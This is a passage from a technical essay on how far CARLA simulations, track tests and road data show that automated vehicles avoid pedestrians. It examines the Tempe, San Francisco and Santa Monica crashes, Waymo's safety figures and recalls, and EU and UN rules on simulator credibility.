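*R-CARLA* (2025) describes a simulator based on CARLA and compares it with small physical F1TENTH race cars on three tracks. Simulating the whole software pipeline, including the sensors, instead of only part of it reduced the difference between simulated and real lap times by an average of 81%. The simulated cars' distance from their intended line also became closer to that of the real cars. Good lap times depend on smooth, predictable driving on a known track, so a close match is little evidence that the simulator reproduces an emergency stop accurately.

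### Controllers trained in CARLA

The end-to-end controller in the small-car experiment was trained on real images and failed on simulated ones. A controller trained in CARLA has the opposite problem, because it learns from simulated images and would have to drive using real ones. Benchmarks that test it in a new town don't measure this problem, since the same renderer produces both the town and the training images.

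Researchers have several ways to prepare such a controller for the road. Domain randomisation varies the lighting, weather and road surfaces during training, so that the controller does not rely on the scene looking a particular way. Researchers can also train the controller on simulated images that a generative model has made more realistic, or adjust the simulated vehicle until it responds like the real one. These methods can help, but showing that the finished controller is safe still requires a test in the real car.

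Few of the studies in the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues deal with this kind of transfer. Nine of the 235 focus on moving a driving policy from simulation to a real vehicle, and 13 use transfer to reduce the reality gap. One study adapted a decision-making policy developed in simulation for a real driving system. The mapping left out papers that were only about training better controllers, so these counts understate the amount of research. Still, they suggest that people who study the accuracy of simulated tests seldom test the same trained policy both in the simulator and on the road.

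How well a controller transfers from simulation to a real car probably depends on which part of it was trained in simulation. In the small-car experiment, the planner worked equally well in simulation and reality when it had exact obstacle positions. A planner trained in CARLA on the positions of other road users may therefore transfer more easily than a network trained on CARLA's images, provided that the real car has good perception. The evidence is thin, because the planner in the experiment was not learned and the obstacles never moved.

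### What a dummy on a closed track leaves untested

None of the experiments considered here tests a controller with a pedestrian in CARLA and then tests the same controller in a full-size car with a dummy. The GoMentum study used a full-size car and a dummy, but with a different simulator, while the dynamometer study used CARLA and a full-size car but had no pedestrians or track runs. The mapping study calls for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four outcomes: pass in both, fail in both, pass only in simulation, and pass only in the physical run.

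Such a benchmark would take a lot of labor, even for one type of crossing at one site. At GoMentum, about eight people spent half a day setting up and another half a day on around 25 runs. At that pace, measuring a transfer rate like 62.5% to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 independent runs, or four days. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes fail on the track would take 299 runs without a failure, or about 12 days, which is nearly 100 person-days for a team of eight.

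Even a large set of track tests would show little about how a real person affects the outcome, because the dummy moved in a straight line at a fixed speed and could not respond to the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it stood still as the car crept towards it. An attentive adult would probably have stepped back, but a child might have run forward. A test with a dummy can therefore be harder or easier than the same encounter with a person, depending on whom the dummy replaces.

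The dummy's manufacturer designed it to look like a real pedestrian to a car's sensors, but it represents one body in one set of clothes. A controller that detects it reliably may still miss someone in a wheelchair, a person bending to pick something up, or a parent half hidden behind a pram. Passing the test many times with the same dummy does not show whether the controller would detect these people, just as extra seeds of one simulated scenario add little.

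The site was also easier to drive than many streets. GoMentum's roads in that area were mostly flat, freshly paved and clearly marked, with speeds restricted to under 30 mph. Apollo used the same detailed map of the area in the simulator and in the car. The tests therefore could not show how Apollo would handle worn markings, an outdated map, heavy traffic or a pedestrian when driving faster.

Vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests can fill some of these gaps, because a car can drive on an empty track while the pedestrian exists only in its sensor data. A virtual child can run out at any speed without endangering anyone. Among the 179 studies in the mapping that try to reduce the reality gap, 28 use vehicle-in-the-loop tests on a road or track and 21 use mixed reality. The mapping also describes a mixed-reality test in which Zofka and colleagues included a real pedestrian, who could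 react. The controller still responds to a partly artificial view, so these tests complement tests with a physical dummy but don't replace them.

The team at GoMentum picked the seven versions by hand, so one collision in 23 runs does not give a rate of collisions per kilometre. A simulated search does not give such a rate either.

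## Pedestrian crashes and injury rates on public roads

Unlike the track tests, public roads have pedestrians who act on their own and enough driving to calculate an injury rate. Investigators have documented in detail how automated cars hit pedestrians in Tempe in 2018, San Francisco in 2023 and Santa Monica in 2026. None of these cars ran the kind of research controller tested in CARLA, but each crash shows what a simulated test would have had to include to reveal the problem beforehand.

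### Tempe: a changing label

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

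| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
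| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have solved the problem immediately, because the software did not by default predict that people would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from her measured speed, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

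A CARLA test that supplied the label "pedestrian" as privileged information would have hidden this fault, because the label would never have changed. A test with simulated cameras and lidar would have exposed it only if the classifier had misclassified the virtual woman and bicycle in a similar way. A simpler test would supply her exact position but keep switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. This would show, without realistic images, whether a change of label disrupts the prediction of her path.

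More driving on the same road had not revealed the fault. Uber's fleet had covered that route about 50,000 times, according to NTSB.

#### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

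Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. The table gives the estimated impact speed if braking had started then. The estimates use the system's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, and the 0.92 g of deceleration that police calculated the car could achieve on that road.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated result |
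|---|---|
| Limits at the time: up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | Impact at 35 mph |
| The same maximum, building up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later | Impact at 23 mph |
| The car's full braking of 0.92 g, with no delay | Stops 1.6 metres short |

By this estimate, removing the one-second suppression alone would have changed little, because the software would still have braked too gradually. The estimate leaves out the pedestrian's movement, and a slower car might have given her time to get clear. A simulated test in which a pedestrian stepped out late could have revealed both the suppression and the gradual braking, but only if it recorded impact speed as well as contact.

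#### Simulations after the crash

Volvo simulated how the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off, would have responded. It ran 20 simulations, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they largely left out the problem of recognition, which Uber's software had failed at. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians.

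Uber re-simulated the crash with software from September 2018. It reported that this version recognised the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed how the software handled people crossing outside crosswalks and had made it keep an object's history when the object's label changed. Like any rerun of a known failure, the simulation is evidence only about this encounter.

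NTSB judged the probable cause to be the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. A test of the software alone would also have missed this. NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### San Francisco: what happened after the impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had stopped in its lane while crossing a road in San Francisco. The impact sent her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

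*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a report for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, mainly about what Cruise told officials. Cruise (2024) filed that report with a California regulator. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
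| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman enters the crosswalk and crosses the robotaxi's lane as it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
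| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent found that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane. A rough calculation supports this. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 4.2 metres to stop, which left a little under 0.3 seconds to respond, but the software took 0.53 seconds to send the braking command.

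A simulated test could reproduce the approach only if another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the car's path. Designers may leave out this scenario because it seems far-fetched. Koopman reports that Cruise staff described tracking the woman through the first collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A falsification search that could vary only the pedestrian's starting point and walking speed would not find the scenario either.

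The test would also need sensors that the car's own body can block. The woman was so close to the robotaxi that its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A simulator that gives the controller her exact position would remove this difficulty.

#### Why the car moved again

The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that the software misclassified the impact with the pedestrian as a side collision and directed the car to pull over instead of staying still. Exponent also found errors in locating the pedestrian and the car itself, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

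Many CARLA tests would end too early to show whether a car would drag a pedestrian after hitting them. CARLA removes a struck pedestrian from its simulated crowd, so nobody would remain under the car. Ending each run at the first collision, as Chance and colleagues recommend, also stops the test before the car can drive off. Dragging the pedestrian would not change a collision count or an injury estimate based on impact speed.

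Engineers could test the decision to move after a crash by giving the software sensor readings from various impacts, including some with a person low on the ground, and checking whether the car stays still until someone confirms that moving is safe. This test does not need an accurate simulation of a body under a car.

Before any contact, the robotaxi also more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rules on approaching people in crosswalks. She did get clear of the lane, so a benchmark that penalises only contact would not have recorded this fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, wrote in a later summary that it had also identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

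After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and running simulations to learn when the car might wrongly pull over again. Insurance Journal (2023) reported Cruise's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would cover 10 million miles in five weeks and 100 million in just under a year. Cruise said that its updated software would have kept the car still after the impact. The recall covered the decision to pull over, but not the late braking or loss of tracking that preceded it.

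### Santa Monica: a child behind an SUV

The Santa Monica crash is much closer to a standard CARLA scenario. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road between that car and an SUV stopped ahead of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in the opposite direction, braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport.

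Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as she emerged and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (KFI AM 640, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation*, 2026). It also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). The injury formula used in HABIT puts the risk of serious injury at about 8% at 6 mph and 20% at 14 mph.

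#### How the human comparison works

This kind of comparison keeps the road, the child's movement and the car's starting speed the same, but replaces the software's response with a modelled human driver's. The modelled driver notices the child, takes some time to react and then brakes. The result depends mainly on the reaction time and how hard the driver brakes.

Waymo's figures imply a small difference in timing between its car and the modelled human driver. If both brake at 8 m/s², the car takes 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human takes 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore travels two metres further before braking, which takes about 0.26 seconds at 17 mph. A modelled driver who reacted that much sooner would have done as well as the car, so the comparison depends heavily on the chosen reaction time and on any assumption that the human brakes less hard.

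Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed. Reviewers can judge whether the model's reaction times fit the data on human drivers, but they cannot have reviewed this calculation before it appeared, because Waymo published it within a week of the crash. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the speed of 17 mph but gives no impact speed and no comparison with a human driver.

An attentive driver is a demanding standard, since many real drivers are tired or distracted. But the driver in this comparison approaches at the same speed as the Waymo car, and a careful person might have driven more slowly.

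#### Should the car have been going slower?

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school during drop-off hours, with children around. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The investigation also covers how the car is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits, and how it responded after the impact.

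The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit where the crash happened, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The table shows how much the approach speed could have mattered. It assumes that the girl always appeared at the same distance ahead, that both drivers braked at 8 m/s², and that the Waymo car began braking after 0.5 seconds and the human after 0.76 seconds. With these assumptions, the first row matches Waymo's figures.

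| Approach speed | Waymo car | Modelled human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.8 metres short | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 2.5 metres short | Stops 1.1 metres short |

The half-second delay is a guess, but the result for the Waymo car at 15 mph does not depend on it. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop a car from about 15.9 mph in the same distance. At 15 mph, the car would also have travelled a shorter distance before braking.

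The Waymo car's faster reaction is an advantage at any given speed, but in this example a human who reacted more slowly and approached at 12 mph would not have hit the child. A comparison that starts when she appears leaves out this difference, because the approach speed is already fixed by then. Whether 12 mph was the right speed depends on how strong the warning signs were, since a car that slowed that much beside every parked vehicle would delay traffic.

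CARLA can represent this problem, and Wang and colleagues tested a controller that slowed before any hidden pedestrian appeared. A test of the kind of caution NHTSA is asking about would need a scene with a school, children on the sidewalk, a crossing guard and stopped cars. The tester should run the same street with and without those cues, and include trials in which no child runs into the road. This would make it easy to distinguish a controller that slows only after seeing the child from one that recognises a risky street. The results should include approach speed as well as impact speed.

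All aspects of the crash were still under investigation when NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026. In November, the Albanian news report *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (Albeu, 2026) described the NHTSA investigation as continuing. That is a weak source for a US investigation, but Reuters also mentioned the inquiry that month and did not report that it had closed.

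### Injury rates for driverless cars

One crash cannot show whether a fleet injures more or fewer pedestrians than human drivers would. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries in the cities where it operates, and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, gave the pedestrian figure as "twelve times fewer" in a statement to KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025), which is consistent with a 92% reduction because one-twelfth is about 8%.

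The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. This is enough to measure the rates of fairly common injuries, but measuring the death rate would take much more driving, by RAND's calculations.

Neither news report gives the number of pedestrian crashes, the human rate used for comparison or a confidence interval, so the percentage reduction is hard to judge. If human drivers would have had 100 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo had eight, the reduction would be 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. If Waymo had two crashes against an expected 25, the reduction would still be 92%, but the interval would widen to 71% to 99%. Uncertainty in the human rate would widen both intervals further.

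#### Is the comparison fair?

The figures come from Waymo itself, and an analyst's choices about which crashes, roads and human drivers to include can change the result. NPR, which discloses that Google supports it financially, reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers. Federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, which limits its ability to leave out unfavourable ones. However, an outside analysis that relies on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions is not completely independent of the company.

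Waymo's cars may drive on easier streets or at quieter times than people do. Comparing rates within the same city only partly corrects for this, because a city has both busy and empty streets. If Waymo's cars met half as many pedestrians per mile as human drivers, a 92% reduction per mile would be an 84% reduction per encounter. To explain the whole difference, human drivers would have to meet about 12 times as many pedestrians per mile, which seems very unlikely. Human drivers' encounters could also be more dangerous, which would explain more of the gap.

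Incomplete reporting probably makes Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers look smaller than it is. Waymo's crash in Santa Monica went into a federal report even though the girl needed no medical transport. After a similar contact with a human driver, the two parties might leave without reporting it. If many minor injuries caused by human drivers go unrecorded, the measured human injury rate is too low. Analysts can adjust for this, but the adjustment is an estimate.

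The injury rate and the Santa Monica model also use different standards, because human crash records include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, while the model assumes a fully attentive driver. A fleet could injure far fewer people than average drivers do and still handle some situations worse than a careful driver would.

Even with these doubts, a reduction as large as 92% is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers in the same cities, if the underlying counts are reasonably large. Waymo's commercial system uses different software and hardware from TransFuser, InterFuser and the other research controllers tested in CARLA, so its road record is not evidence of how safely those controllers would drive, even if they score well in CARLA.

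### A software fix that road data called into question

A fleet with a low overall injury rate can still have a specific fault. In 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which warn drivers that children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. NPR reported that in one of them, the car passed moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Waymo said the fault had caused no injuries, so it would not have shown up in a count of injured pedestrians.

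Many of the cars stopped or began to stop, but then moved off too soon. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car giving way to a bus could drive on because its software had classified it as blocking the bus. To detect this fault, a simulated test would have to keep running after the car stopped, with the bus still stopped, for long enough that the car might move off again.

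Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the following month. Peña told KSAT that he believed the update had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers" in this area. Further incidents followed, and the NTSB is investigating one that occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with similar cases there.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

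The later incidents are direct evidence that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show that it had no effect. The affected software had been on the road for about three months before the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query, so more incidents could have happened afterwards even if the rate had fallen. Waymo's months without a citation are also hard to interpret, because they include the summer holidays and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. Measuring the update's effect would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and how many they passed illegally. Checking Peña's claim would also require knowing the share of stopped school buses that human drivers pass illegally.

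## What regulators and safety cases require of simulated evidence

A manufacturer needs an authority's approval to sell a driverless vehicle in the European Union, and simulation can form part of the evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for vehicles that park themselves or drive themselves within a defined area or along a fixed route. Under the EU's scheme for small series, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit for automated parking, but leaves the rules on simulators unchanged.

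Approval testing can combine simulation, track tests and road drives, but it "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which simulated runs cannot replace. They include tests with a pedestrian dummy standing in the lane, one crossing at 5 km/h and one swerving within the lane.

The regulation allows simulation particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or a road. The manufacturer must then show that the simulator is valid "for the scenario concerned", including how well its results correlate with physical tests. This correlation can be hard to show because the scenarios that most need simulation often have the least physical data for comparison.

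### What the law expects when a pedestrian steps out

The EU limit for a pedestrian who steps into the lane uses the time to collision, which is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the car's speed. The car has to avoid a collision if the time left is more than

T = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the car's speed, β is its deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ is the delay before it starts to brake (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full strength (0.3 seconds). The last column of the table converts the time into a distance.

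| Car's speed | Time to collision | Distance to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 3.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 7.8 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 19.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m |

The limit applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane. If someone steps into the lane 7 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, a collision would not breach this provision.

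A separate provision requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. It gives no minimum distance, so read literally it would cover someone who steps off the kerb 3 metres ahead of a car at 60 km/h. No car could brake in time, so the time limit presumably applies here too. For guidance on these crossings, the regulation suggests using scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars.

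For a pedestrian who is hidden at first, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h before hitting someone would comply. Under the injury formula used in HABIT, the risk of serious injury is about 70% at 50 km/h and 32% at 30 km/h. By Waymo's account, its car in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h or slightly more, so it would have come close to this standard or met it. A benchmark that counts only contacts would record a collision in each of these cases and miss the speed reduction that the law requires.

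The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle poses no more risk than a human-driven one, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. An average collision rate over a whole benchmark is therefore not enough, because it can hide frequent failures when pedestrians cross suddenly.

### The credibility assessment

General EU rules on virtual testing, reproduced in *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods by a manufacturer*, require load assumptions and a mathematical model that reflects the complexity of the structure. These requirements suit structural parts such as bumpers and seat mountings better than a camera used to detect pedestrians. For simulators of automated driving, the 2022 regulation adds a credibility assessment, which the manufacturer documents in a "simulation handbook".

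The handbook must describe the purpose of the simulated tests, the simulator's assumptions and the limits of its reliability. It also lists the scenarios used to validate the simulator, with the limits of each parameter. The assessment then defines an "envelope" within which the results can support approval. If the envelope covers only adults crossing in daylight, even a thousand successful runs at night cannot support approval until the manufacturer extends the validation.

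The next step is verification, which checks that the software correctly implements the model its designers intended. The manufacturer looks for coding errors, estimates numerical errors such as those caused by the length of the time step, and changes the inputs slightly to learn which ones affect the results most. These checks do not test whether the model is realistic, so a simulator can pass them even if its brakes are twice as strong as the real ones.

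Validation compares the simulator with reality. The European Commission suggests measures such as the detection rate, the car's position and speed over time, and the moment when braking begins. The manufacturer chooses how closely the simulator has to match reality and justifies that choice. It can validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, or test them together. The Commission allows "one or more" of these approaches.

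That flexibility is a weakness because a manufacturer could validate only the vehicle model, which may be the part that matters less. In the small-car experiment by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, large errors in the simulated steering did not affect the verdicts, but errors in perception reversed them. The authority may run its own physical tests of the complete simulator but is not required to.

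The manufacturer also has to estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the model's parameters and its assumptions, then calculate how much this uncertainty could change the results. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer should add safety margins. The regulation distinguishes random variation, which nobody can remove, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which better measurements can reduce.

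The manufacturer must also store every version of the simulator that produced data for approval, trace each result to its set-up, and document the training of the people who run the simulator. Models that use randomness must allow an exact re-run, which is a problem for CARLA.

These rules would exclude a bare collision count, but they set no numerical threshold for simulator accuracy, so two authorities could reasonably reach different decisions on the same handbook.

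### The UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. One text is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the same session also voted on a second text, a Global Technical Regulation meant to work with other certification systems too.

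The type-approval regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, starting a six-month objection period. Unless more than a fifth of those countries object, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest.

Both UN texts combine evidence from different sources. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the Global Technical Regulation as requiring virtual, track and real-world testing, a company safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and that manufacturers must show that their track and road tests are credible too. This requirement makes sense for track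 tests, since a hand-triggered dummy caused some of the variation at GoMentum.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Japan's representative explained that the UN texts rely more on the safety case, company processes and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A set of simulated runs with no failures would therefore support one claim in the safety case, but would not by itself determine whether a vehicle passes.

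For example, the claim that a shuttle will stop for people crossing in plain view holds only if the shuttle detects them in time, decides to give way, and brakes as hard as expected. CARLA runs that give the controller exact pedestrian positions support only the decision to give way. If nobody has tested detection or measured the shuttle's braking, more runs of the same kind cannot supply the missing evidence.

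The official guidance on interpreting the UN rules is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft covers simulator credibility and the tests authorities use to confirm a manufacturer's evidence. It also reports that experts were due to review the draft in September 2026, with a vote expected in March.

### The United States and California

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they do not need an authority to accept a simulation handbook before they sell a car. The regulator can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it did with Cruise and Waymo.

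The UN's draft Global Technical Regulation could bring the American approach closer to the European one. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including how the US position on it might relate to future domestic action. The request does not require anyone to validate a simulator. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the draft uses the safety-case approach rather than setting a single performance threshold.

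California also requires state permits to test and deploy driverless cars on its roads. The Cruise robotaxi in the 2023 crash was operating with the state's permission, so a permit doesn't prove that a company has tested its software for every serious kind of pedestrian collision.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, also centres on the safety case. It helps an assessor look for missing arguments and evidence, but does not set how many collision-free simulated runs are needed to show that a car is safe for pedestrians.

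### A dossier with 1,000 clean runs

Suppose a company wants EU approval for a small driverless shuttle that carries seated passengers and runs at up to 50 km/h in a town centre. Its learned controller has completed 1,000 CARLA runs without hitting a pedestrian. The company submits that result along with some videos and a description of the controller.

The first thing missing is a precise claim. The company needs to list the streets, speeds, weather and light in which the shuttle will operate, and the kinds of pedestrian encounter that the runs cover. If all the simulated pedestrians are adults walking at 5 km/h, the runs don't show how the shuttle would respond to running children or people in wheelchairs. The company can add these pedestrians to CARLA, but it also has to validate the simulator for them.

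The dossier also needs to show how many runs tested the controller's ability to avoid pedestrians. The company could repeat each run with the shuttle's response to pedestrians switched off. If the unresponsive shuttle hits someone in only 400 of the 1,000 runs, the other 600 are weak evidence that the controller avoids people. With 400 independent encounters, the upper bound on the collision probability rises from 0.3% to about 0.75%, and it would be higher if many runs repeated the same scenario. The company should then sort the 400 by time to collision. At 50 km/h, the EU limit is 1.41 seconds, so encounters with a time to collision of four seconds don't test the hard cases.

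A controller could also get through all 1,000 runs by braking hard for every shadow. The EU's physical tests check for this by placing something harmless in the lane, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. The shuttle must not respond with emergency braking harder than 5 m/s². Simulated runs with people who stay on the sidewalk would give further evidence if the company reports how often and how hard the shuttle brakes.

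#### Checking the simulator

To verify the simulator, the company should halve the time step and run the encounters again. If the closest distances change noticeably, the original step was too long. The controller may also respond differently when it receives images more often, so the company should keep the image rate fixed while changing the physics time step.

Publishing the random seeds would not make the CARLA runs exactly repeatable. The company could save the sensor data and commands from every run so that an assessor could examine what the controller received. Feeding the saved data back to the controller is only an open-loop test, so the company would still need to repeat the closed-loop runs and report how much they vary. It is unclear whether an authority would accept this in place of an exact re-run.

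To validate the simulator, engineers would need to compare the real shuttle's braking, and the distance at which it detects a dummy in different lighting, with the results in CARLA. They would then stage complete encounters on a track and repeat each one in the simulator. The company should set the acceptable difference before it sees the results, or it could choose a tolerance that the simulator happens to meet.

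The remaining uncertainty determines the safety margin. Suppose the simulated shuttle starts braking after 0.2 seconds and slows at 8 m/s², so it needs 14.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the measurements allow for a delay of up to 0.3 seconds and a deceleration as low as 7 m/s², the real shuttle could need 17.9 metres. An emergency stop in CARLA with less than 3.1 metres to spare would therefore not establish that the real shuttle would stop in time. The margin matters less when the shuttle slows gently at a crosswalk, because it could still brake harder.

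#### What more simulation cannot supply

After this work, the company still needs the EU's physical tests. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and position, which makes it harder to prepare the controller only for a few known cases. The minimum list of scenarios includes a crossing pedestrian who starts out of sight in parking facilities, but not on ordinary streets. The authority can ask for extra scenarios, and for a shuttle in a town centre it should ask for the hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street.

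A record of zero collisions also leaves the dossier with no evidence about what the shuttle does after a collision. The regulation requires the shuttle to aim to stop, and allows it to resume normal operation only after self-checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe state. Given the Cruise crash, this behavior deserves its own test, with sensor readings from different kinds of impact.

Overall risk is the hardest item to demonstrate. The European Commission suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, counting all deaths, not just those of pedestrians. Confirming that target with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. The whole set of CARLA runs covers 8.3 hours if each run lasts 30 seconds. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles, each driving ten hours a day, would take five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

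The company therefore cannot show directly, before approval, that the shuttle meets the target. It would have to combine crash data for comparable vehicles with measurements of how often pedestrians step out and how well the shuttle responds when they do. The regulation allows other measures of risk if the manufacturer can justify them. It also requires annual reports after approval showing that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed.

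### How much weight simulation should carry

*A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions* (Stadler, Montanari and colleagues, 2022) describes an "immense test space" that pushes developers towards virtual testing. Two other reasons are the danger of physical testing, which also motivated CARLA's developers, and frequent software updates. At the pace of the GoMentum study, 1,000 track runs would take about 40 days, so a company that releases software every month could not repeat them for each version.

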